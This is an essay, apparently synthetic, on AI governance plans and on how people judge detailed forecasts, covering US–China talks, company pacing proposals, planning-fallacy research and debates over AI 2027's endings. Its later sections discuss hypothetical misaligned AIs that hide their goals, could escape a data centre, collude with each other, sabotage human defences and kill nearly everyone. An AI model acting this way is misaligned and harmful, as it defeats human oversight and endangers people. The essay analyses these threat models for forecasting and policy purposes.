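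The September summit in Washington produced a formal dialogue and a channel for reporting serious incidents. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would count or what each side would have to tell the other. The White House said the two countries had also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI in general. The Chinese statement quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) still uses the term "AI".

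In a speech on 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) adds that Trump was reluctant in September to accept new guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead. The dialogue includes no commitment to slow development, according to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026).

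Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen later that month. According to Bessent, they agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This goes further than Biden and Xi's 2024 agreement, which covered only decisions to use nuclear weapons. Compliance would be very hard to check, because an outsider can't see whether an officer studied an AI's recommendation or approved it without studying it. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reports that new American restrictions on AI chips were already testing the improved relationship.

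These steps closely resemble the start of Friedman's gradual approach. America and the Soviet Union also set up a hotline in June 1963, a few weeks before they signed the test ban, though the hotline did not stop them from building thousands more weapons. The deal in *AI 2040* begins in 2029, so the contacts are not late by that schedule. But the schedule also requires a crash programme on verification by about 2028, and a channel for reporting incidents does not provide one.

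### Companies and Congress

On 30 November 2026, both leading American companies proposed ways to control the pace of AI development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research.

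In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (December 2026), the AI Futures Project's forecasters estimated that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or one day for every two or three weeks of delay. Smaller-scale research at Anthropic continues, and its competitors have not stopped. The delay may still be useful as an example for others.

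OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (November 2026), a company would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before passing each limit. The suggested measure is perplexity, which is lower the better a model predicts text. A model that always gives the correct next word a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4.

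Four days later Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026). He published the company's perplexity figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that the measure misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also argued that it would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which can make a model much better at long tasks without improving its predictions of ordinary text.

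In 1972 America and the Soviet Union agreed to freeze the number of their missile launchers but not their warheads, and then put several warheads on each missile. A limit on perplexity could similarly lead companies to compete on whatever it leaves out. But Kaplan's willingness to publish figures helps, because companies can't negotiate a limit until they have something to measure.

Companies can also abandon voluntary limits whenever they choose, which a law could prevent. The three main bills before Congress would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department, according to a December survey by Hashim, Irwin and Ford. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards, while Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before release. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside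 AI companies and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow.

Of the three, the SAFE AI Act is closest to the American half of Plan A, and it would fit Kokotajlo's later idea of regulating at home first and then inviting China to match those rules. But it would bind only companies subject to American law, and most of its measures would start 18 months after passage. If Congress passed it in January 2027, they would start in mid-2028, a few months before the presidential election that decides America's course in *AI 2040*.

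## What experiments show about detailed stories and judgement

The AI Futures Project thinks that writing a plan as a story shows the writer where the plan fails, though it admits that a vivid story can also seem more likely than it is. Psychologists have studied both effects since the 1970s, mostly with students and everyday events. In their experiments, detail sometimes makes people notice problems and sometimes makes them more confident, depending largely on what the experimenter asks them to write down.

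### Stories that seem likelier than their endings

In July 1982, Tversky and Kahneman questioned 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two superpowers would suspend relations. The combination can't be more likely than the suspension alone, since the suspension is part of it. Yet the average estimate was 0.14 per cent for the suspension and 0.47 per cent for the invasion and suspension together. (These are geometric means, which reduce the influence of extreme answers.)

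This mistake is called the conjunction fallacy. The forecasters also gave a 30 per cent drop in American oil consumption a 0.22 per cent chance, but gave the same drop together with a dramatic rise in oil prices a 0.36 per cent chance. A group of 245 Canadian students put the chance of a flood drowning more than 1,000 people in North America at 2.2 per cent, and the chance of such a flood caused by an earthquake in California at 3.1 per cent.

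Each forecaster saw only one version of the question, so none gave contradictory answers. Similarly, readers of a success story see the ending together with its causes, and have probably never estimated how likely the ending is on its own.

A plausible cause seems to produce much of the effect. In another of Tversky and Kahneman's experiments, 58 per cent of 115 students thought a man was more likely to be over 55 and have had a heart attack than simply to have had a heart attack. Only 29 per cent of a second group made the same mistake when the age and the heart attack belonged to different men. This is a problem for scenario scrutiny, which requires the writer to give every actor a reason for what it does. Good reasons make a story more coherent, but they can also make it more convincing than it should be.

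Many later experiments have reproduced the conjunction fallacy, but psychologists still disagree about how much of it is due to people taking "probable" to mean something like "plausible".

Imagining an outcome may be enough to make it seem more likely, even without explaining it. In *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event* (Carroll, 1978), 97 students imagined either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning the 1976 American presidential election before it took place. Those who imagined Carter winning thought his victory more likely than did those who imagined Ford winning. Explaining the result as well as imagining it made no further difference. In a second experiment, 93 students imagined a good or bad season for a college football team. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict an invitation to a major bowl game, but their predictions of the team's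 record did not differ. Other researchers found similar effects when people imagined winning a contest or being arrested. These results fit the simulation heuristic.

Writing several scenarios helps people avoid fixing on one, but it can make all of them seem more likely than they are. In the 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*, Philip Tetlock described exercises in which experts worked through detailed alternative futures for countries such as Canada. Afterwards, the experts gave many of these futures higher probabilities, so the total for mutually exclusive futures came to more than 100 per cent. The effect was strongest among flexible thinkers, who were usually the better forecasters.

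In *The Rise of the Futurists*, Montgomery and Nelson (2020) apply these findings to military scenarios about AI. They expect that more vivid and detailed scenarios will seem more likely, and that planners will fixate on one scenario even when they have several. This is a reasonable inference from the older experiments, but they did not test it.

### People ignore their own pessimistic stories

Plans differ from elections because the planner usually wants the plan to succeed and has some control over it. *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (Buehler, Griffin and Ross, 1994) found that people underestimate how long they will take to finish their own tasks, but not how long other people will take. When they predict their own times, they think about their plan and pay too little attention to how long similar tasks took before.

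An obvious remedy is to have people imagine the plan going badly. *People Focus on Optimistic Scenarios and Disregard Pessimistic Scenarios* (Newby-Clark, Ross and colleagues, 2000) reports a series of experiments that tried this. In the first, 78 students each chose an assignment due within three weeks and described how they would complete it. Some wrote a realistic scenario, others a best case or a worst case. The realistic scenarios mentioned about 0.5 future problems on average and the worst cases almost six, so the students could think of plenty of problems when asked to.

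But the groups then gave nearly the same predictions of when they would really finish. On average they expected to finish 1.35 days before the deadline, but they finished almost exactly on it. Two thirds took longer than they had predicted.

In the second experiment, 107 students each wrote three scenarios, and only the first was clearly related to their final prediction. In a third experiment, with 99 students, writing the worst case before the best case didn't help either. In both experiments, the dates in the pessimistic scenarios were more accurate than those in the optimistic ones.

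The team then asked 98 students to write stories about sending in their tax returns. Optimistic stories had to end 28 days before the deadline and pessimistic ones on the deadline, and the events had to be either plausible or implausible. Each writer then predicted when they would really send the return. Another 98 students each read one of the stories, along with the instructions its writer had received, and predicted when its writer would really do so.

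| Story | Writer's prediction (days before deadline) | Reader's prediction (days before deadline) |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic, plausible | 19.5 | 24.3 |
| Optimistic, implausible | 11.9 | 18.8 |
| Pessimistic, plausible | 14.0 | 3.5 |
| Pessimistic, implausible | 15.8 | 9.3 |

A plausible pessimistic story had no more effect on its own writer than an implausible one. Newby-Clark and colleagues conclude that people are motivated to disregard pessimistic stories. Readers took the pessimistic stories seriously, but they also trusted the optimistic ones. Readers of optimistic stories expected the return to be sent about 20 days early, but the writers they were paired with sent it about 11 days early. Readers of pessimistic stories expected it to be sent 6 days early, and it was actually sent 13 days early.

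So outsiders are less attached to a plan, but a single story can still mislead them. Someone whose only source is *AI 2040* is much like a student who read only an optimistic story about a tax return. Critics such as Davidson did better partly because they used the plan's growth rates and chip counts to work out what would happen if the deal failed.

The experiments with Carroll's students and with the tax returns seem to conflict, because imagining an unwelcome election result can change people's forecasts while imagining a late assignment doesn't. Newby-Clark and colleagues suggest that people feel they have more control over their own projects and expect to overcome any obstacle. If they are right, a failure story will affect voters more than the AI company whose plan it describes.

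Many of the longest success stories are written by teams, but working in a group doesn't solve the problem. In the experiments reported in *Collaborative planning and prediction*, people predicted when they would finish group projects, first individually and then together. Discussion made their predictions more optimistic because it drew attention to the factors that would help the project succeed.

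### Listing what must be done and narrating how it gets done

Two studies of Christmas shopping show why "being specific" is incomplete advice. Buehler and Griffin (2003) found that people who concentrated on a detailed plan for their shopping predicted earlier finish dates than others did, but finished no earlier. Kruger and Evans (2004) asked people how many days their shopping would take, and had some of them first list everyone they planned to buy presents for. Those who made the list gave longer estimates, according to *Unpacking Estimates of Task Duration* (Hadjichristidis, Summers and Thomas).

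The difference probably comes from what each exercise brings to mind. A shopper who lists recipients remembers an aunt they had forgotten and sees that there is more work to do. A shopper who plans to visit the bookshop on Tuesday and the toy shop on Thursday imagines the work getting done, and probably imagines that the toy shop has the right toy. For the same reason, a reader may be more cautious about a treaty after reading that "inspectors must be able to check every large data centre in both countries" than after reading a scene in which the inspectors arrive.

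Listing a task's parts doesn't always make people more cautious. An experiment with Amazon Mechanical Turk workers found that breaking down a to-do list did not reduce the planning fallacy. Carney (2023) found that breaking tasks into parts lengthened time estimates only when people thought of the uncertainty as a matter of chance.

The choice of items matters too. Hadjichristidis and colleagues asked 152 students how long it would take to format a document. A question that mentioned quick changes, such as adding italics, produced shorter estimates than one with no breakdown. A question that mentioned slow changes, such as inserting phonetic symbols, produced the longest estimates, though not clearly longer than those with no breakdown. In another experiment, 101 students estimated how long they would take to get ready for a date. They gave longer estimates if the question mentioned the first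 step, taking off their jogging clothes, than if it mentioned the last, putting on their chosen outfit. Mentioning steps that people would have thought of anyway made no difference.

The effect of breaking an activity into parts also depends on whether people want it to last. *How do consumers estimate a good time?* (2011) reports experiments by Tsai and Zhao in which people expected to spend more time on a pleasant event when it was broken into parts, and less time on an unpleasant one.

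A list of ways something could happen can also make it seem more likely. People asked about "death from diabetes, influenza, pneumonia or any other disease" may think of causes they would have missed if asked only about "death from disease". The list of ways through the second stage in Karnofsky's "success without dignity" may raise a reader's confidence in the same way, whereas a list of everything that has to go right in the first stage may lower it. Both lists can be accurate, so a writer who includes only one will give a misleading impression.

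### Imagining that the plan has already failed

In a premortem, a team assumes that its project has failed and each member writes down reasons why. In an experiment by Mitchell, Russo and Pennington (1989), people who imagined that an event had certainly happened gave about 30 per cent more reasons for it than people who considered that it might happen, but nobody assessed whether the reasons were any good. Advocates often cite the experiment for the claim that a premortem makes people 30 per cent better at correctly identifying the reasons for future outcomes, which, as Collins points out in *The premortem*, it did not show.

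Collins calls the research on premortems "thin" but describes two later experiments. In 2010, Veinott and colleagues had 178 students assess a plan for a lockdown during a flu epidemic. Imagining that the plan had failed reduced their confidence about twice as much as listing its pros and cons, or listing only its cons, did. Their confidence rose again when they thought of solutions. Lower confidence doesn't necessarily mean better judgement, and the experiment could not show whether the plan would have worked.

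Gallop and Bischoff (2016) came closer to measuring quality. They divided 101 experienced programme managers and engineers into teams and gave each team 45 minutes to find the risks in adding a new kind of fuse to a torpedo. Some teams used a premortem and others used ordinary brainstorming. Expert scorers judged that the premortem teams found more risks that were both original and plausible. The scenario was based on a real project, and the premortem teams were also better at finding the serious, hard-to-predict risks that project had missed.

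*Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, 2021) reports four studies with 2,345 people in total, who made predictions about basketball or fantasy football, set themselves health goals or solved anagrams. Imagining failure reduced people's confidence, but it also made them more likely to blame the failure on things outside their control, such as bad luck, especially compared with people who had imagined success. It did not make them do more to improve their results. An AI company that blamed its imagined failure entirely on a reckless Chinese rival could similarly become less confident without changing anything it does.

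### From tax returns to decades of AI

Most of these experiments concern familiar tasks that take minutes or weeks. The students had written assignments before, knew their deadlines and soon found out how wrong they had been. Nobody has managed a transition to superintelligence, and people who write about one may wait ten years to learn whether a step was realistic. We therefore can't use the results to work out how many years to add to a schedule. Newby-Clark and colleagues also warn that their findings may not apply to groups, to tasks without deadlines or to organisations with formal scenario methods, such as the oil company Shell.

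The Istanbul result applies best to AI success stories, because it concerns professionals judging an international crisis, and they made an error of logic that could be detected without waiting for the outcome. The planning fallacy applies most directly to the parts of a success story that are ordinary projects. One example is the one or two years that Plan A allows for developing verification equipment, since that estimate comes from people who want the programme to succeed. Steps such as aligning a superintelligence have no similar finished tasks to compare with, so for them the experiments are only a general reason for caution.

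Optimistic plans can still be useful evidence. In the assignment experiments, students who predicted an earlier finish tended to finish earlier, although most were too optimistic. Scenarios can also reveal practical problems. Montgomery and Nelson cite Dark Winter, a 2001 exercise about a smallpox attack, in which policymakers learned that hospitals had no spare capacity and that state and federal authorities would come into conflict. The exercise had no comparison group, so a checklist might have revealed the same problems.

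### Rules for writing a success story

Before writing any scenes, a writer should list what the good ending requires, especially the slow or tedious requirements that a story would tend to skip. Working backwards may help, since *Backward planning* reports that people predict later finishing times when they go through the steps in reverse from the completed task.

The next step is to write down how likely each requirement is, before estimating the chance of the whole story. Tversky and Kahneman tested something similar with a survey question. They asked students what percentage of men had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one. Of the students, 65 per cent wrongly gave the second group the higher figure. This fell to 31 per cent when students first estimated the percentage of men over 55, to 25 per cent when the question asked for numbers of men out of 100 instead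 of percentages, and to 11 per cent with both changes. So a writer might ask in how many of 100 worlds like ours China signs the deal, and in how many of those the deal lasts ten years.

For each step the story depends on, the writer should then assume the step has failed and explain why, including at least one cause the story's heroes could have prevented. Karnofsky's failure story does this well, because the manager could have listened to the colleague who doubted the chart. The writer should also decide in advance what would make them lower their estimate, since the students who imagined almost six problems each did not change their predictions.

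Finally, people with no stake in the plan should each estimate the odds before discussing the plan with one another. They should see the list of requirements and the failures as well as the story. Ideally, they would make their first estimate before reading the story, so they can notice if it changes their minds without giving them new evidence.

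## Whether hopeful and catastrophic stories are held to the same standard

A writer who lists everything a good ending requires and gives each item a probability will usually find the ending less likely than it first seemed. Stories of catastrophe have requirements too. In the race ending of *AI 2027*, an AI has to become misaligned, hide this from its makers, gain control of factories and weapons, and kill nearly everyone before anybody can stop it. Optimists and pessimists each complain that readers check their side's stories more strictly than the other side's.

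### What each side complains about

Pessimists say they have to describe exactly how a disaster would happen, while optimists can just expect things to work out. Nielsen (2024) writes in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* that sceptics think the risks sound like low-quality science fiction and want detailed, plausible scenarios before they take them seriously. He gives three reasons why such scenarios are hard to provide. If a person can describe a route to extinction in detail, finding it didn't take superhuman intelligence. A convincing warning would make people act, which might prevent the disaster it describes. Anyone who thinks of a workable way to kill everybody should hesitate to publish it.

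Nielsen still thinks it reasonable to ask for a detailed argument. When Szilard and Einstein warned President Roosevelt about nuclear weapons, they explained which materials could sustain a chain reaction and what American institutions should do. His three reasons also justify leaving out only part of the story. A pessimist may be unable to name the weapon a superintelligence would use, but can still explain why it would be misaligned, why its developers would fail to notice and why governments would trust it.

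Vitalik Buterin has made a similar complaint about the critics of Plan A. In a 2026 comment that Zvi quotes, he says they call the plan naive about human coordination, yet see nothing naive in "assuming that the ASI [artificial superintelligence] transition will just go well by default". He adds that they worry about the power Plan A would give governments, but not about the power superintelligence would give whoever controls it. Buterin says he would lean towards Plan A if he were confident that superintelligence would otherwise arrive in 2030. He would still call the plan naive, but he would consider every other option "naive squared".

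Many of these critics don't expect superintelligence soon, so they make no assumption about how its arrival would go. Buterin accepts that their position makes sense if AI is a normal technology. His complaint applies to people who expect superintelligence soon but still examine only the treaty.

Optimists complain that readers accept catastrophic stories with gaps that would make them reject a hopeful plan. Readers of a story about a treaty immediately ask about the Senate, the inspectors and Taiwan, but a story about an AI defeating the whole world can leave out most of the fighting because readers accept that something so intelligent would find a way.

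### Multiplying steps and counting routes

Simple arithmetic can make a plan look hopeless even when each step is likely, and make a disaster look almost as likely as not even when each route to it is unlikely. A plan that needs ten independent steps, each with an 80 per cent chance of success, has only about an 11 per cent chance of working. If a disaster can happen through any of five independent routes, each with a 10 per cent chance, the chance that at least one of them happens is about 41 per cent (1 − 0.9⁵).

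People can describe either a hopeful or a catastrophic outcome as a chain of steps. One critic of Yudkowsky and Soares's book listed five conditions for an AI catastrophe: people build superintelligence (90 per cent), ordinary training fails to align it (30 per cent), better methods fail too (30 per cent), no near miss leads to a shutdown (40 per cent), and the AI is able to kill or disempower everyone (80 per cent). Multiplied, these give 2.6 per cent. Some pessimists instead list what has to go right for people to survive, and put the chance of ruin above 90 per cent.

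The probabilities of survival and ruin must add up to 100 per cent, so a writer can check an estimate by calculating it both ways. Someone who lists ten requirements for survival and gives each an 80 per cent chance will put the chance of ruin at 89 per cent. If the same person lists five requirements for ruin and gives each a 50 per cent chance, the chance of ruin comes out at 3 per cent, so at least one of the lists must be wrong.

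### The multiple-stage fallacy

In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican nomination. He gave Trump at best an even chance at each, and so about a 2 per cent chance of passing all six. By late March 2016 Trump had passed four. Silver's numbers implied a 25 per cent chance of passing the last two, but prediction markets implied about 75 per cent.

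Yudkowsky used this example to explain what he calls the multiple-stage fallacy, in which somebody makes an event look improbable by dividing it into many stages. He sees three common errors:

- People forget that each probability should assume success at all the earlier stages. If Trump has already won several primaries, he is a stronger candidate than Silver believed. Even people who know this tend to adjust too little when they only imagine the victories.
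- They overlook other ways of reaching the same result.
- They avoid high probabilities for fear of seeming overconfident, so they can drive the total towards zero by adding stages. Somebody who already doubts the conclusion will be tempted to add more.

The reference entry *Multiple stage fallacy* points out that Silver's original 2 per cent may have been a reasonable estimate. His mistake was to imply that Trump, after passing the first four stages, would still have only a 50 per cent chance of passing each of the last two.

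The first error matters a lot for plans like Plan A because their steps share causes. Suppose there is an even chance that governments are competent about AI. If they are, each of ten steps has a 95 per cent chance of success, and if they aren't, each has a 65 per cent chance. The average for each step is still 80 per cent, but the chance that all ten succeed is now 31 per cent instead of 11. Each success is evidence that governments are competent, so after nine successes the tenth step has about a 94 per cent chance.

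If each of the ten steps has a 95 per cent chance once the earlier ones have happened, the whole plan has about a 60 per cent chance. But a writer needs a reason to use such high numbers. Some pessimists agree that the steps are connected but think this makes the odds worse, because they have already seen governments handle COVID-19 badly. If each step has a 65 per cent chance instead, the plan's chance falls to about 1 per cent.

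Multiplying the probabilities of stages isn't a mistake in itself. Yudkowsky's most extreme example was Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics, the freezing of people in the hope of reviving them later, would work. Kaufman replied that each of his probabilities did assume success at the earlier stages, and that he had included only one route because it was far more likely than the others. A commenter in the same discussion said that top forecasters in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament, used this method all the time. A critic who alleges the fallacy should therefore name the missing route or the number that is too low.

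The opposite mistake makes an event look too likely. In *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy*, TFD notes that someone who slightly overestimates the probability of each of many routes will greatly overestimate the total. If the five routes to disaster each have a 5 per cent chance instead of 10, the chance of disaster falls from 41 to 23 per cent. TFD adds that people seldom do this calculation, and just say there are many ways for something to happen and leave the reader to imagine a high probability.

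The total chance of disaster is lower when the routes share a cause. Suppose all five routes require misaligned AI, there is a 20 per cent chance of that, and each route then has an even chance of happening. Each still has a 10 per cent chance overall, but the chance of disaster is now 19 per cent and can never exceed 20, however many such routes someone adds.

### Which steps to count

The multiplication should include only the steps that the story's outcome depends on. A detailed story contains many others, because its writer has to choose a particular company, country or weapon. Plan A has China build data centres in Canada, and one reader quoted by Zvi can't imagine Canadian voters agreeing to this. If they refused, China could build the data centres in another country that it couldn't easily defend. The step to count is therefore that some suitable country agrees.

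The same rule applies to the "race" ending. The treaty's AI, Consensus-1, releases a dozen biological weapons in major cities, waits while they spread, and then triggers them with a chemical spray. An estimate of the chance of extinction should depend on how likely it is that the AI has any method that works, so the low probability of this exact method is no reason to lower the estimate.

Zvi argues that every scenario, including the one that really happens, contains some rather unlikely events. Readers who doubt this can look back over the past year. A scenario without surprises would be even less likely than one with them.

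This is a good answer to people who reject a story as soon as they find something strange in it, but a weaker defence of a plan that needs a particular surprise. Somebody wins the lottery almost every week, but a family can't plan to pay its mortgage that way. Zvi accepts this, and says a good plan should not rely on too many specific strokes of luck. The same argument defends catastrophe stories against objections to their incidental oddities, but not against objections to the steps the catastrophe depends on.

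### Defence stands still in the race ending

The best-known criticism of the race ending comes from Vitalik Buterin (2025), in *My response to AI 2027*. He asks whether a superintelligence could kill everyone as easily as the story describes, leaving aside when it will arrive and whether it will be hostile. In the story, the leading AI gains enormous powers while everyone else's ability to defend themselves stays roughly the same, even though by 2029 the world has cures for cancer and ageing and can copy human minds into computers.

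Buterin thinks people in such a world would also be much better protected against disease. He roughly estimates that cleaner air could reduce the spread of an airborne disease fourfold, immediate warnings to infected people threefold, and stronger immune systems by a factor of 1.5. With the combined 18-fold reduction, someone with measles who would otherwise infect about 15 people would infect fewer than one, and the outbreak would die out. But this estimate also depends on a chain of assumptions. If the measures achieved only factors of 2, 2 and 1.2, each infected person would still infect about three others.

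Buterin makes similar arguments about hacking and persuasion. Developers could use AI to find and remove bugs before releasing a program. People could each have their own AI to warn them when a smarter one was manipulating them. None of this guarantees a human victory, but he thinks a good chance that an attack would partly fail might deter an AI that already held a powerful position. His defences would work only if Consensus-1 did not already control local security forces, could not hack them all at once, and had not persuaded people that defending themselves was unnecessary.

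Kokotajlo (2025) answered point by point in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*. He imagines that in 2028 the leading companies and their AIs buy, merge with or crush their competitors. Nearly all the new technology then comes from misaligned AIs, which would sabotage any defence that threatened their plans. People also have no loyal AIs of their own, because in this ending nobody learns in time how to make an AI loyal to anyone.

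The reply is consistent with the story, but Kokotajlo acknowledged that, as far as he could remember, the published text had left out what happened to the competitors. The story depends on that step, because if a strong rival had a trustworthy AI, Buterin's defences might exist. The slowdown ending does describe a merger of the American companies, so readers can object that five rivals would have to cooperate within weeks. The race ending avoids that objection partly by omitting the subject. Its version is easier to believe in one respect, because the companies have more than a year and a superintelligence could help the leader drive the others out of business.

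Kokotajlo also conceded that real events would probably be messier than the scenario, which its authors had kept simple to save words. He could imagine a war instead of a single clean attack, but still thought people would lose, because even a country whose computers were safe from hacking would have to defeat armies of robots built in America and China.

Other readers filled the gap by appealing to the AI's intelligence. One wrote that a superintelligence would probably have a better way to kill people than any plan a reader could invent, and another that a person can't be expected to think like a superintelligence. Both points are reasonable if nothing of comparable ability opposes the AI. But optimists can use the same premise, since an equally intelligent aligned AI would presumably find defences that nobody has thought of. Buterin remarks that if 100 million superintelligent copies can't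 produce secure code, superintelligence must be much weaker than the scenario supposes. The argument therefore depends on who has such an AI and whether it is aligned.

Tom Davidson defended part of Buterin's case. He argued that it would be suspicious if an AI failed to propose defences that human experts could think of, so a company could compare its AI's 50 best ideas with the experts'. Kokotajlo replied that people would disagree about what a missing idea meant, just as outsiders who think OpenAI should reform its governance can't agree on whether its failure to do so is sinister. Davidson also doubted that misaligned AIs would always side with one another, because people could offer one of them a reward for exposing the rest. Lukas Finnveden, another commenter, thought people were unlikely to offer a large enough reward.

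In a comment under Kokotajlo's post, Yudkowsky made a simpler objection to the hope that defence will keep up. Some people had developed delusions after long conversations with chatbots, and he asked where the AI was that could talk them out of their delusions, and why nobody had built it beforehand. That is a fair question for Buterin, since somebody has to build and install his defences as well as invent them, though one missing product doesn't show that defences will always be late.

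Kokotajlo finally challenged Buterin to write his own scenario in a few pages, running to about 2035, in which misaligned AIs win leaders' trust but still can't take over. He expected Buterin to get stuck on who would build the protective AIs, and when. He later gave Davidson the same task. This applies scenario scrutiny to a critic, and it is fair as long as a critic's failure to write the story isn't treated as proof that the catastrophe is likely.

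### Whether too much has to happen on time

Another critic of *AI 2027* objected that too many things have to happen as described. Coding assistants have to greatly speed up research, new methods have to arrive roughly on schedule, and society has to stay fairly calm while AI takes over office work within months. The critic also found it absurd that Agent-4 could escape from its data centre but doesn't try.

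Not all of these objections make disaster less likely. Slower research would delay it and give people more time, but if Agent-4 escaped, it might come sooner. Counting every implausible detail as evidence against catastrophe would be the same mistake as rejecting Plan A because of Canada.

The pseudonymous physicist titotal made a narrower criticism, of the model behind the dates. To predict when AI will outdo the best human programmers, the model extrapolates a trend in the length of programming tasks that AI can complete, measured by how long they take people. Many different curves fit the existing data. According to titotal, one reaches tasks of infinite length by 2030, while another with the same number of adjustable parameters reaches only tasks that take people a few months. titotal thought people shouldn't base life decisions on a model with so little support.

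AI Futures Notes' *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* acknowledges several mistakes, including a programming error that had moved the predicted date forward by nine months. The project paid titotal $500 for finding the problems. After corrections prompted by titotal and another critic, plus a few the project made on its own, the median in one version of the model moved from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of the predicted system arriving by the end of 2027 fell from about 55 to 30 per cent.

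But the project defends its decision to publish the model. It argues that the alternative is pure intuition, and that using both is better. People also can't avoid relying on some estimate. For example, someone who decides whether to attend law school without considering AI is implicitly assuming that AI won't transform the profession soon. The project had invited others to write their own scenarios, and titotal contributed "Slopworld", though not as a forecast.

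titotal's criticism weakens the date more than the ending, because a catastrophe in 2031 would be just as bad as one in 2030. The date still matters a little, since Buterin and Kokotajlo agree that people would have more defences if superintelligence arrived later.

### Who has to prove what

Karnofsky puts the burden of proof on people who think luck could not be enough. The economist Maxwell Tabarrok puts it on people who want restrictions. In a comment Zvi quotes, he says societies should not give up property rights or hand power to new institutions without an extremely clear vision of the risks and solutions. Zvi objects that this would forbid people to act on a problem until they knew how to solve it. Tabarrok is right that new powers can be hard to take back, but building a superintelligence can also be hard to undo, so he needs a further reason to demand proof from only one side.

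A related problem arises in negligence cases, where a plaintiff has to prove a breach of duty, causation and damage. If each has a 60 per cent chance of being true and they are independent, the chance that all three are true is about 22 per cent. Schwartz and Sober explain in *The Conjunction Problem and the Logic of Jury Findings* that the plaintiff then either wins with a case that is probably false or loses despite proving every part of it. For the whole case to be more likely than not, each part would need a probability of about 79 per cent. Critics of AI stories should likewise decide whether each step has to be likely or the whole story does, and apply the same standard to stories they prefer.

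Unequal stakes can justify requiring a higher probability for one claim than for another. Suppose a bridge collapse would cost $1 billion, and an inspection that would certainly prevent it costs $1 million. The inspection is worth paying for if the chance of collapse is more than one in a thousand, so an engineer who wants it needs far less evidence than one who wants to skip it. But replacing the bridge for $500 million would be worthwhile only if the chance of collapse were more than 50 per cent. The stakes determine how likely a collapse must be to justify acting, but both engineers still have to check the calculations.

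A pessimist who recommends developing inspection equipment for AI chips needs a much less convincing disaster story than one who recommends stopping AI training worldwide. Zvi says it is not obvious that Plan A would be justified if superintelligence were unlikely, because the plan would do real harm if superintelligence never came. How convincing a hopeful story needs to be also depends on what it is used to recommend. A small chance of success may be a good reason to try an inexpensive safeguard, but a poor reason to build something that could kill everyone.

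The two biases can also do different kinds of harm. Haggstrom (2024), in *On optimism and pessimism standing at the brink*, notes that too much optimism may lead people to release unsafe technology, while too much pessimism may lead them to give up. He thinks undue pessimism about whether companies and governments can agree to hold back is especially dangerous. A company that expects its rivals to race has less reason to stop, so expecting a race makes one more likely. Pessimism about whether researchers can align AI has less of this effect, because believing in an alignment method doesn't make it work.

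This is a reason to be careful about calling a treaty impossible, but not a reason to call one likely. Haggstrom criticises *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 report by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, for being optimistic about alignment but extremely pessimistic about China's willingness to hold back. He considers this combination very dangerous because it makes racing look both safe and unavoidable.

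Critics also need to compare a plan with a realistic alternative. Zvi accuses the writer Ramez Naam of judging Plan A's restrictions against a world in which AI advances at full speed and nothing goes seriously wrong. Naam did say he would change his mind if he saw evidence of fast takeoff, a risk of losing control, and AIs that might plausibly want to do harm. Zvi expects such critics to raise their demands whenever somebody meets them. He may be right, but nobody can tell until someone offers the evidence.

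### Two endings and five questions

The endings of *AI 2027* make a good comparison because the same team wrote both, and they share one history until October 2027.

| Question | Slowdown ending | Race ending |
|---|---|---|
| What does the ending need most? | Agent-4 accepts being shut down, researchers align its successors within months, and a small committee doesn't seize power for good | Agent-4 builds a successor that serves it, no rival with a trustworthy AI survives, and the attack overcomes all defences |
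| Where does luck come in? | Two committee members change their votes, and China decides against war | The vote goes the other way, and nothing exposes the AIs' plans before 2030 |
| Who has to cooperate unusually well? | Five American companies give up their projects within weeks | Misaligned American and Chinese AIs keep a bargain with each other |
| Could anyone in the story check the AI's alignment? | Not reliably; Safer-4 might only seem aligned | Not reliably; people see warning signs about Agent-4 but can't be sure |
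| What if a step fails? | Most failures lead back towards the race ending | The AIs can wait or try another method, but an aligned Agent-4 would prevent this ending |

The race ending is more plausible in two ways. It mostly requires people to follow their existing incentives, and its AIs can recover from several kinds of failure. The slowdown ending allows fewer chances to recover, which is also why MIRI's researcher found it so unrealistic. A reader can therefore find the slowdown ending less plausible while holding both endings to the same standard.

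The two endings are closer to equal on alignment. The slowdown ending depends on training having worked on Safer-4, while the race ending depends on it having failed on Agent-4 and its successors. AI 2027 gives reasons for both, but a reader who thinks current training methods usually work will find the catastrophe hard to believe, however carefully the attack is described. The race ending is weaker on the fate of rival companies and on human defences, where it depends on steps that the text barely describes.

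The authors also claim more for the race ending than for the slowdown, because they wrote the race ending as a forecast and the slowdown only as a way out of a bad start. Kokotajlo called the slowdown a "terrifying path" in an interview with Rodriguez. Because the race ending is a forecast, an unlikely step weakens it more than it would if the ending were only a warning.
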